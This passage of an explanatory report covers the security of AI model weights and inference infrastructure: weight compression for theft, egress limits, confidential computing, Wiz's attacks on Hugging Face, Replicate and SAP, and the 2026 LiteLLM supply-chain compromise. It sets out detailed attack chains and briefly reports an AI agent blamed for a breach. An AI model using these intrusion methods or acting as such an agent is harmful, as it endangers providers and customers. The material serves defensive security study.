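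Their method replaces small groups of weights with the closest match from a table of typical groups, so the thief sends only the table and a list of matches. After expanding the copy, they trained it further to recover lost ability. They tested the method on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 56.5%. The copy, compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and then expanded and retrained, scored 54.9%.

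The repair used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of what the model's developers had used to train it. Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, which then scored no better than guessing. The repaired model's knowledge therefore came from the compressed weights rather than the extra training.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when the researchers compressed it to about a tenth of its size, although they also gave it only a twentieth as much repair training as the smallest model, so the two results are hard to compare. They suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. For that model, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not run full evaluations, so nobody knows how well the repaired model would work. Their abstract describes 16-fold to 100-fold compression with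 minimal trade-offs, but they tested the model's abilities only at the low end of that range, and only on the smallest model.

These ratios are also relative to weights stored at 16 bits each. An operator who stores a trillion parameters at 8 bits has already halved their size, so compression gives a thief only half the reported ratio. If the result from the small model held at that size, storing 1.15 bits per parameter would shrink the trillion-parameter model from 1 TB to about 144 GB, and copying it at 1 Mbit/s would take 13 days instead of 93.

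A thief can also send data slowly enough to blend in with normal traffic. Brown and colleagues model the risk as a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a thief who needs *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With their assumed *p* of 0.1%, a thief who needs 93 days succeeds 91% of the time, and compressing the weights so that copying takes 13 days raises this only to 99%. Compression matters much more against a better defender. If the daily chance of detection is 5%, the thief succeeds less than 1% of the time without compression and about half the time with it.

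Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed daily chance of detection is a simplification, because a thief who sends more data per day is easier to spot. Compressing the weights also uses computing power on the compromised servers, which the defender might notice.

Researchers tested three ways of changing the weights to hinder a thief. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the thief's costs by only 3–10%. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together, was also disappointing, because a thief can convert the pieces back to a common arrangement. The most promising was a watermark, a faint pattern in the weights recording when and where that copy was in use. It survived further training, but they did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it. A watermark can help a developer prove that a model in circulation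 is theirs and work out which server it came from, but it cannot prevent theft.

### Anthropic's egress limits

The best-documented attempt to use the size of model weights as a defence comes from Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls this involved. Many follow established practice at other companies, but Anthropic regards its limit on egress bandwidth as more unusual and experimental. Egress bandwidth is the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights.

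The limits slow down any large transfer and make it conspicuous, so security systems can block the unusual traffic before the copy is complete. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough over time that an attacker would find it very hard to copy the weights undetected, even after compromising much of its other infrastructure. Its announcement gave no rates, so outsiders cannot place its limits in the table above. Anthropic did report that setting limits had already helped by forcing staff to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

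An egress limit works only if the weights have no other way out. An intruder with a suitable cloud role might copy a checkpoint into a bucket belonging to another customer of the same cloud provider without crossing the restricted connection. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists a separate control that prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Another control rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials, so a stolen key is useless on the attacker's own computer. Code running on an approved machine passes that check, so the egress limit remains the main obstacle to copying out large amounts of data.

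The intruder must also be unable to change the limit. A setting inside the container would not stop someone who had escaped to the node, but equipment elsewhere on the network would still enforce the limit.

An employee could also carry the weights out on a portable drive. Any Anthropic employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. An inference engine needs the weights all the time, so it cannot work this way. An intruder in the engine therefore gets its access to the weights without needing a new approval.

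Anthropic does not intend ASL-3 to withstand certain attackers, including state-sponsored groups that specifically target the company, around ten other groups with comparable resources, and insiders with lasting access to the systems that process weights. The 2026 risk report says that defending against the most capable of these attackers requires more security investment than Anthropic has made so far. It claims only that egress limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect.

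Critics have questioned whether Anthropic meets even the narrower standard. Anthropic serves its models partly from other companies' data centres, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that its weights can be no safer than those companies make them. (The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out Anthropic's safety commitments.) ASL-3 requires protection against corporate espionage teams. According to the post, these include teams at the companies that host the weights, and Anthropic is unlikely to be able to resist them. Anthropic's 2025 document requires these companies to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. That is a reasonable answer if they comply, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

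The document also suggested that Anthropic might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments, without matching physical security, to test how much such isolation would slow its staff down. It also planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

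### How low a limit can go

A network limit cannot be lower than the traffic that users need, which depends heavily on what the model produces. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That comes to about 3 TB a day, an average of roughly 280 Mbit/s. An intruder who could use all of that capacity would copy the 3.6 TB model in a little over a day. Adding one image per user raises the traffic to about 150 TB a day.

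Limits on individual servers can be much stricter. If a thousand servers shared the text traffic equally, each would send about 0.28 Mbit/s on average, and copying the 3.6 TB model through one of them at that rate would take more than three years. An intruder who controlled many servers could send a different part of the model from each, so these limits depend on keeping the intruder from spreading to other servers.

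Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the software that generates images or speech, so that the machines holding its weights need only enough bandwidth for text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes reducing the text traffic as well. Natural language compresses well, generally better than weights do, so a developer who compresses replies can set a lower limit without inconveniencing users. In the paper's most restrictive design, the strongest model sends only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply to the user.

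Another rule, recommended in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), is to let the server send a message out only if it matches an incoming request. This would stop planted code from opening a connection to the attacker's computer, which is how most ordinary intrusions send out stolen data. The intruder would instead have to send requests from outside and hide data in the replies. That paper and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) study how to check a model's replies for hidden data.

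According to Anthropic's October update, the company is running a prototype of a related check on real customer traffic to verify that outputs came from a particular set of weights. It also signs all tokens that pass between its internal systems, which has so far exposed one rare and harmless fault.

### RAND's security levels

Much of this work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They asked which attackers a developer could keep out and what it would take. A summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking weights. The RAND report estimates how feasible each would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

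The RAND report defines five security levels. A developer at SL1 can stop amateurs. SL3 is meant to stop organised cybercriminals and insiders, and SL5 a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. These levels are not equivalent to Anthropic's levels with the same number. For example, ASL-3 does not cover insiders with lasting access to the weights, whereas RAND's SL3 covers insider threats.

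The scale helps in judging the defences above, because their value depends on the attacker. An egress limit might defeat a criminal who has found a flaw in an inference engine and wants quick results. A state agency might wait months, compress the weights, corrupt the equipment that enforces the limit or recruit someone with access to the building. The 2024 report therefore combines many measures, including fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access to them and stronger barriers around the interfaces through which users reach the model. According to the report, a company could not reach SL5 at the time and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

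Later work has focused on that highest level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a US national programme to achieve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to turn the definition into requirements for AI data centres.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers secrets much smaller than weights, namely the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, which a person can sometimes pass on in a brief conversation. It identifies 44 ways to attack them. Egress limits offer little protection because the source code for a new training method might be only a few thousand bytes long. Most other things an intruder finds in a machine-learning process are also small enough to get past these limits. At 1 Mbit/s, a megabyte of stolen credentials and prompts takes eight seconds to send out.

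### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to keep some intruders from reaching the weights at all, whereas egress limits apply once an intruder has reached them. The hardware encrypts a program's memory so that neither the machine's owner nor other software on the machine can read it. Nevo and colleagues recommended confidential computing for protecting weights while they are in use, which ordinary disk encryption cannot do.

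*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), describes how a developer could serve a model this way. The weights stay encrypted in storage. A server starts the inference program in a protected virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the server's other software cannot obtain. The processor also computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip, a step called attestation. A separate key service releases the key to the weights only if the fingerprint matches that of an approved program. The program then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. Users' prompts can also stay encrypted until they reach that memory.

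Hardware isolation has to include the GPU, because the GPU does most of the calculation. NVIDIA introduced support for this with its H100 generation. The protected virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they send each other, and the GPU prevents the rest of the server from reading its memory.

With these protections, an attacker who takes over a node could still shut down a protected program but could not read its memory. The same applies to a cloud provider's administrators, which partly answers the criticism that weights are only as safe as the company hosting them.

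Confidential computing does not protect the weights from an attacker whose code runs inside the protected program. A malicious pickle file or an exploited memory error in the inference engine puts the attacker's code in the same memory as the decrypted weights, where it can read them as the engine does. Attestation is unlikely to reveal this, because the fingerprint describes the program as it started and does not change when someone exploits a flaw in an approved program.

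Designers can still restrict what intruding code does. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Its servers have no remote login for administrators and are designed to keep no user data after replying. Apple publishes the software for inspection, and a user's device sends requests only to servers that can prove they run a published version. Apple built the system to protect users' requests from everyone, including Apple, and not to protect weights. But the same restrictions would leave an attacker who broke into an inference engine with fewer tools and fewer ways to avoid detection.

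In autumn 2025, academic researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks on the processors that provide this protection. Each uses a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. The board cannot decrypt the data passing through it, but the processors encrypted the same data at the same address identically every time, and the researchers used this regularity to defeat the protection.

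The Battering RAM board cost about $50, and the TEE.fail device, which worked with the newer DDR5 memory, cost less than $1,000. TEE.fail also had the most serious consequences for AI. The researchers extracted the keys that processors use to sign fingerprints, which let them make an unprotected machine appear protected. They showed that this could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection, which relies on the processor beside it. A key service that accepted such a machine as protected would send it the key to the weights.

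Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and NVIDIA also treats them as out of scope. The attacks require physical access to the server, so they don't help an intruder who comes in over the internet. They do matter to a developer who rents machines and hoped not to have to trust the data center's operators.

### What is publicly known about stolen weights

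As of December 2026, no developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) appears to have confirmed that an intruder copied the model's weights from a compromised machine.

The closest public case is that of Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and adapts models for other businesses. In October 2026, it discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to reach customer accounts. It first reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets, but later said it had found "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a "limited set of accounts", as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. On 24 October, attackers also got into Fireworks's development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them, and ran their own programs on those machines.

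News reports disagree about which intrusion exposed the models. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* attributes the exposure to the stolen credentials and describes the models as partially created. The Russian business magazine Инк lists model weights among the data compromised in the second attack. Fireworks does not say in either account that anyone copied a complete, working model. Even so, intruders reached customers' private weights at a company that hosts models.

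Better-known leaks began with people who had legitimate access. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model spread online after Meta shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. He said the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked.

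Other recent incidents did not involve stolen weights. In spring 2026, contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models without permission, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to internal datasets and credentials in July, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

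Theft of model weights may actually be uncommon, because an intruder can profit from a model without copying it. Fireworks believes its attackers were LLMjacking, which means using or reselling access to AI models at somebody else's expense. LLMjacking requires only a working key, whereas a thief who copies a trillion-parameter model must also find expensive GPUs to run it on.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has stolen frontier weights, because companies do not always disclose intrusions. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, relaying a New York Times investigation, describes how a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. OpenAI told its employees and board but kept the breach from the public for more than a year and did not contact the FBI, reasoning that the forum contained no customer data. A company could make the same argument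 about stolen weights, which are not customer data either.

The victim may not know that its weights were copied. Copying a checkpoint leaves the original intact, and the storage logs show a file read like the one that occurs whenever a server starts. Someone who publishes or sells stolen weights risks exposure, particularly if the weights contain a watermark, but a state agency or competitor that runs the model privately leaves no public copy for the developer to find. Even a company that knows it has an intruder may need weeks to establish what the intruder reached, as Fireworks did.

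## A malicious model on a shared inference service: Hugging Face in 2024 and similar demonstrations

Companies such as Fireworks run models for many customers, or tenants, on shared machines. Many hosting services also let customers upload models. Since a model can contain code, an attacker can run code on such a service by uploading a model, without a software flaw or a stolen password. A free account may be enough. It is harder to get from that model to other customers' models, data or passwords, which is called cross-tenant access.

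In 2024, researchers at Wiz published tests of three such services: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They reached systems or credentials beyond their own account on all three.

### From a copied model to the cluster's secrets

Hugging Face's Inference API let people try a model from the hub in their browser. To test how the service handled a malicious model, Wiz copied GPT-2, an old language model from OpenAI, changed it so that loading it would run their code, and uploaded the copy privately. When they sent it a request, Hugging Face loaded the model, and the code gave them remote control of the process. They later made a more convenient version that answered questions normally but ran a command when a message contained a certain keyword.

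The code ran in a pod on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. The table shows how the researchers got from there to the cluster's secrets.

| Step | What allowed it |
|---|---|
| Run code in a pod | Any user could upload a pickle model, and the service loaded it without restriction |
| Get the node's cloud credentials | Pods could reach the metadata service, a common default on Amazon's Kubernetes service |
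| Learn the cluster's name | The node's role could list the account's machines by default, and their labels contained the name |
| Get a Kubernetes token with the node's role | Amazon's service accepts a node's cloud credentials as proof of its identity |
| Read stored secrets | A node has to fetch the secrets of the pods it runs |

None of these steps required a bug. Wiz had seen pods with access to the metadata service so often that it had already built a public training exercise around this technique. Wiz recommends the newer version of the metadata service with a "hop limit" of one, which makes the service's replies expire after one network step. They then reach programs running directly on the node but not pods, which are normally one step further away.

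In Wiz's original account, the researchers got as far as listing the cluster's pods and reading secrets, which they argued could have led to other customers' data. According to a later summary in Wiz's threat database, the team did reach other customers' models, apps and datasets. In TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), Hillai Ben-Sasson of Wiz says of the three services together, "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts". The published evidence for Hugging Face supports only the narrower claim that the researchers obtained secrets that could have given them access to other customers' data.

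Hugging Face says it resolved all the issues. It does not list the individual fixes, but it mentions stricter separation between the areas where models run and the rest of its systems. It also began using Wiz's products to check its cloud settings and find vulnerabilities, so the two companies had a business relationship when they published their accounts.

### Write access to every customer's app

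The second finding concerned Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting AI apps. A customer supplies a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building a container. Some run while Hugging Face builds the container, and others run when the app starts. Wiz first ran its code in the finished app and found the environment well isolated. It then ran the code during the build, which took place in a different environment with weaker limits.

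The build machine was connected to an internal container registry, where Hugging Face stored the finished images of many customers' apps. (A container starts from an image, which is a packaged copy of a program.) The registry didn't restrict each build to its own customer's images, so Wiz could download and overwrite all of them.

This write access creates a supply-chain risk because other machines fetch the images and trust them. If an attacker replaced a popular app's image, Hugging Face would run the attacker's version the next time the app restarted, with any passwords the owner had given the app, and present it to the app's users. The owner would find nothing wrong in their source code because the change would exist only in the image. Wiz reports having the necessary permission but does not report replacing any customer's image. It recommends requiring a login even for registries that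 only internal machines can reach.

### Replicate: altering other customers' results

Replicate also hosts models that customers upload as complete containers. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the researchers uploaded a malicious container and ran code in it as root. Replicate had blocked some of the obvious ways to extend the attack by giving the pod no service-account token and no special rights over the node.

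But the pod also had a second container, which ran a program Replicate called the director. Replicate trusted the director to pass requests and results between the model and the rest of the company's systems. The two containers shared the pod's network, and the researchers' container had permission to read and create raw network traffic. The researchers could therefore watch the director's unencrypted connection to a central queue, which held requests from many customers.

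The queue required a password, which the researchers could not find, but the director had already logged in, so they inserted their own commands into its open connection. Each request in the queue included the customer's prompt and an address to notify about the result. The researchers took out a request, changed the address to a server they controlled, and put the request back. Their server received the prompt and the model's output, and they showed that it could alter the output. They planned this test around a second account of their own to avoid touching other customers' requests.

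An attacker could have used the same method to read other customers' prompts and send them false answers, without needing access to their models or machines.

Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024) explains how this happened. The company knew it needed to encrypt its internal traffic but believed network isolation gave it time to do so. It had overlooked the network the model shared with the director. On 2 February 2024, less than a day after consulting Wiz, Replicate removed all model containers' permission to handle raw traffic, which was enough to block the attack. By 20 February it was also encrypting all internal traffic from model pods. It found no evidence that anyone else had known about or used the flaw.

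### SAP AI Core: one barrier around a trusting network

Companies use the SAP AI Core service to train and run models, often with data from their other SAP and cloud systems. In *SAPwned*, Wiz researchers began as ordinary customers with permission to create AI projects. They submitted a training job, and SAP ran their code in a pod, as the service is supposed to do.

A proxy running beside the job filtered its traffic and blocked nearly all access to the internal network. SAP also rejected job settings it considered dangerous, such as running as root, but it let the researchers choose another user ID, and they chose the proxy's. The proxy's traffic was exempt from filtering, so theirs was too. Another permitted setting let them see the proxy's processes and take its access token, which they used to study the network's configuration.

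They found several services that trusted anyone who could reach them:

- A logging service revealed cloud keys for a storage bucket with logs from SAP's services and customers' pods.
- Six shared file systems required no login and held code and training data in folders sorted by customer.
- A server for installing software on the cluster also required no login. It disclosed passwords for SAP's internal image and software stores, with permission to change their contents.

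The installation server was the most serious exposure because it also accepted new software. The researchers had it install a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster. With those rights, they could read the cloud credentials that customers had stored with SAP, which give access to systems outside AI Core. Wiz illustrates this with keys from its own account and says it compromised no customer data.

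Wiz reported the problems on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first one and replaced the relevant secrets on 16 February, but the researchers got around the fix 12 days later with two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the flaws by 15 May. According to Wiz, the takeover could have been a minor incident if the internal services had required logins, because an attacker who got past the proxy would have gained much less.

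### Escaping through the GPU software

In these demonstrations the researchers mostly bypassed the container by using networks and credentials that the provider had left accessible. Flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to a machine's GPUs, let them break out of the container directly.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains one such flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which became public in July 2025. When a GPU container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host machine. The helper inherited environment variables from the container's image, which the customer controls. One standard Linux variable can make a program load an extra library, so an attacker could put a malicious library in the image and use that variable to make the helper load it. On a shared GPU machine, the attacker could then read or change the models and data of every customer with a workload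 there.

The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. Wiz proved the escape by writing a file to a host machine and doesn't report using the escape against a live service. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes an assessment from 18 July 2025, the day after Wiz published, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

Wiz had used an earlier flaw in the same toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, against live services. That flaw could make the host's whole file system appear inside the attacker's container. Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld (2026) compare the results on three providers, where they started each time as a customer with an ordinary workload:

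- On Microsoft's Azure, the researchers gained no access to other customers, according to Conference Intel's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a summary of an earlier version of the talk.
- On Replicate, they found the password to the central queue on the node, so the company's earlier repairs did not keep them out of it. Replicate's security staff noticed the intrusion, and the exposure was limited.
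- On DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the node held powerful Kubernetes credentials. Slides by Ben-Sasson and Riancho show a cluster of 727 nodes, with access to models, source code and customers' secrets.

These three cases are the best evidence on how much a provider's design matters, because the flaw was the same in each. Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld attribute the different outcomes to the services' architecture and security practices. But the cases don't show how common each outcome is. Conference Intel reports that the researchers compromised more than ten providers with this flaw and chose these three to illustrate the range of outcomes.

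### Later tests on other platforms

Other researchers have since found similar weaknesses. Praetorian's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a security test on an unnamed platform. The testers signed up for a trial account and deployed a model that fetched code from a web address given in each request and ran it. The malicious code arrived only after deployment, so a scan of the uploaded model could not have found it. The model's container could reach the provider's internal services and databases.

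Praetorian warns that an attacker could plant further backdoors in the provider's infrastructure before the trial account closes, so deleting the account would not remove the attacker. This danger is plausible, but Praetorian does not describe testing it. Because the provider is anonymous, outsiders can't check Praetorian's findings or find out what the provider changed.

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes an attack on Google's Vertex AI in which the malicious model ran in the victim's deployment instead of the attacker's. Google's upload software saved models in a storage bucket with a predictable name and did not check who owned the bucket, so an attacker who created it first would receive the victim's model. Google's service fetched the file about 2.5 seconds after the upload, but Hadad's program needed only about 1.4 seconds to replace it with a malicious pickle file. The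 attack worked only if the victim had not yet used the default bucket in that region and had not chosen another.

Once the victim deployed the model, the code took an access token from the metadata service. In Hadad's test environment, the token gave read access to models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including one complete model with its weights, and to the names of the victim's database tables. Google made the bucket names unpredictable on 31 March 2026 and added an ownership check on 15 April.

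### Why the service ran models that its scanner flagged

In 2024, Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled the ones it considered dangerous, but Wiz found that the Inference API still ran them. Hugging Face wrote that it had three options: ban pickle, do nothing, or allow pickle while reducing the risk. It chose the third "for now" and warned that it might eventually drop support for pickle.

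A ban on pickle files would have hurt many legitimate users. Even in March 2025, *PickleBall* found that 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face were available only as pickle files. Requiring PyTorch's restricted loading would have been less drastic, but it would still have blocked some popular models. Of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 219 contained at least one model that the restricted loader rejected. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

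Hugging Face could instead have refused only the files that its scanner flagged. But JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that scanners miss some malicious models and flag some harmless ones. A false alarm does little harm if it only adds a warning label, but it takes a customer's working model offline if the service refuses to run it.

Scanning has improved since 2024 but still misses attacks. In September 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that it had uploaded a malicious pickle file to Hugging Face without detection. The following month, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2025) announced a collaboration to add its analysis to the hub. In November 2026, JFrog found a credential-stealing model on Hugging Face that had no weights and drew no warning, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face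 Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

Banning pickle would not have solved the problem either. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. An attacker could put code in a model's configuration file, and the library would run it even if the user had refused remote code. A host that accepts strangers' models therefore has to plan for some of them to run malicious code, whatever their format.

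### How model hosts isolate customers in 2026

Wiz and several hosting companies recommend a stronger barrier than an ordinary container. One option is a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. An attacker who breaks out of a container inside a microVM still has to escape the microVM to reach other customers. Another option is gVisor, software that itself handles most of a container's requests to the operating system, which reduces the container's direct contact with the host's kernel.

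Modal, which runs customers' code on shared infrastructure, says it isolates untrusted code with virtual machines or gVisor. By default, that code can't accept incoming connections or use the customer's other resources on the platform. Northflank says it runs GPU workloads in microVMs with direct access to a GPU, and uses gVisor on machines that don't support this. These are the companies' own descriptions, not the results of independent tests.

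A virtual machine would not have stopped all the attacks above. At Replicate, the model could still have reached the director's connection if both containers had run in the same virtual machine. At SAP, the main problem was an internal network with many services that required no login. Northflank also notes in its comparison of the methods that neither microVMs nor gVisor replaces network restrictions and careful handling of credentials.

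Stronger separation also uses more memory and GPU capacity, which are expensive. Cloudflare describes a system that saves both by running several models in one container as separate processes. That may be reasonable when the host has chosen and checked every model, but it would be riskier with models uploaded by strangers, because an attacker who escaped from one process would already be in a container with other models.

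### What criminals have done with malicious models

Researchers' demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but they can't show how often criminals carry it out. Companies such as Wiz choose promising targets, employ specialists and publish their successes. They also stop before doing serious harm, so their tests provide little evidence of how quickly a provider would notice someone copying customers' data or how much that person could take.

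Public reports of malicious models on Hugging Face mostly describe attacks on people who download them, not on the shared service. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, May 2026) reports that a repository imitating an OpenAI model installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated the number. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories that found five malicious models in the GGUF format, with 2,428 downloads in total.

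A campaign in autumn 2026 came closer to Wiz's scenario because it targeted GPU servers. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) relays Pluto Security's findings about 31 repositories that posed as small test versions of the Qwen2 model. If the operator allowed remote code, the repository's Python script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency. Some versions also opened a backdoor. Hugging Face's scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, so they missed the scripts. A later version could escape its container and take over the host machine.

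Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. Nine machines, apparently from one cluster, started mining together and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. As far as Antipov's account shows, the victims ran the models on their own servers, so the campaign is not evidence that one customer of a hosting service attacked another.

Model hosts also face real intruders. In mid-2024, a few months after Wiz's report, Hugging Face detected suspicious activity in Spaces and had to reset keys and tokens, according to TechTarget. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports another intrusion in July 2026, which the company blamed on an autonomous AI agent system.

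Outsiders would find it hard to count attacks that closely copied Wiz's method. Wiz uploaded its model to Hugging Face as a private model, so a scan of public repositories would not have found it. Only the hosting company can see such models and the commands they run.

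## The LiteLLM compromises of 2026: stealing the credentials a process holds

In 2026, criminals twice compromised LiteLLM, an open-source Python package that many AI developers use to send requests to AI models run by other companies. Organisations installed the malicious code themselves, whereas in the attacks on model hosts, the researchers uploaded their own code.

Each model provider has its own interface and issues its own keys. LiteLLM, made by BerriAI, lets a program call more than 100 models through a single format, so developers can switch providers without rewriting their code. Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments.

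Developers can use LiteLLM as a library inside a program, and the program supplies a provider's key with each request. They can also run it as a gateway, a separate server that handles model requests for a whole organisation. The gateway stores the organisation's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, and gives each user a different key that works only at the gateway. This lets the organisation track spending and control access in one place.

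An inference engine typically holds one model, the prompts sent to it and a few credentials for storage. A gateway has no weights to steal, but it can hold keys for every provider the organisation uses, and the prompts and replies for all of them pass through it. The keys also work from the attacker's own computer unless the provider restricts them. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* notes that LiteLLM's library carries less risk than its gateway because the library doesn't have to store everyone's keys centrally.

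### From a security scanner to the package index

The first attack began with Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security that many projects run automatically when they build software. In late February 2026, an intruder exploited a badly configured job in Trivy's GitHub repository and stole an access token. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once. According to Aqua, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the replacements. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code.

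LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up the malicious one. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes two further mistakes: all the build steps shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing LiteLLM were stored there as environment variables. Trivy, a scanner with no need to publish software, could therefore read the token for PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages.

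The attackers then uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. They did not change the project's public source code, so a developer who reviewed the code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Its malicious code was in the gateway's main file and ran when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a start-up file that ran the code whenever Python started in the same environment, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Some victims may not have known they had LiteLLM, because agent frameworks such as CrewAI install it automatically.

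The second version also contained a bug that started processes uncontrollably. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch noticed the problem when his computer ran out of resources while he was testing a code editor plugin, and he raised the alarm. Trend Micro thinks the code could otherwise have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, a figure that many later articles repeat. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first user report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine. The difference matters to anyone checking whether they were exposed, because an installation at noon UTC falls outside the shorter period. LiteLLM's advice to check all installations up to 16:00 UTC covers both periods.

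PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. This figure doesn't measure the number of victims, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time accepted whatever version was newest. Projects that had pinned an older version were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official container image.

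### What the code collected

The malicious code searched for more than 50 kinds of sensitive data. It read environment variables, configuration files, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the SSH keys that people use to log in to other machines. It also looked for AI service keys, which on a gateway could include keys for every provider.

The code looked for some of the most valuable credentials outside the machine. It requested the machine's cloud credentials from Amazon's metadata service, and could use either the older or the newer version of that service. If it found Amazon credentials in environment variables, it also used them to read passwords from Amazon's separate stores for secrets.

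On Kubernetes, the code used the pod's service-account token to request all the secrets in the cluster. It then tried to start a pod with access to the host's disk on every node and install a backdoor on each host. The default role does not permit these steps. Trend Micro found this capability in the code but no confirmed case of its use.

The code also installed a backdoor, disguised as a system monitoring service, on the machine it ran on. The backdoor restarted after a reboot and checked a server about every 50 minutes for another program to run. Removing LiteLLM would therefore not have ended the attackers' access. When Trend Micro examined the server, it was returning a YouTube address, which was a signal for the backdoor to do nothing. Nobody has confirmed that the attackers used the backdoor to deliver another program.

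The code encrypted the stolen data before sending it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Only the attackers had the key to decrypt it, so a victim who had recorded the traffic could not tell which passwords it contained. Trend Micro points out that a rule allowing connections only to approved addresses would have blocked this transfer.

### Mercor and the lists of exposed companies

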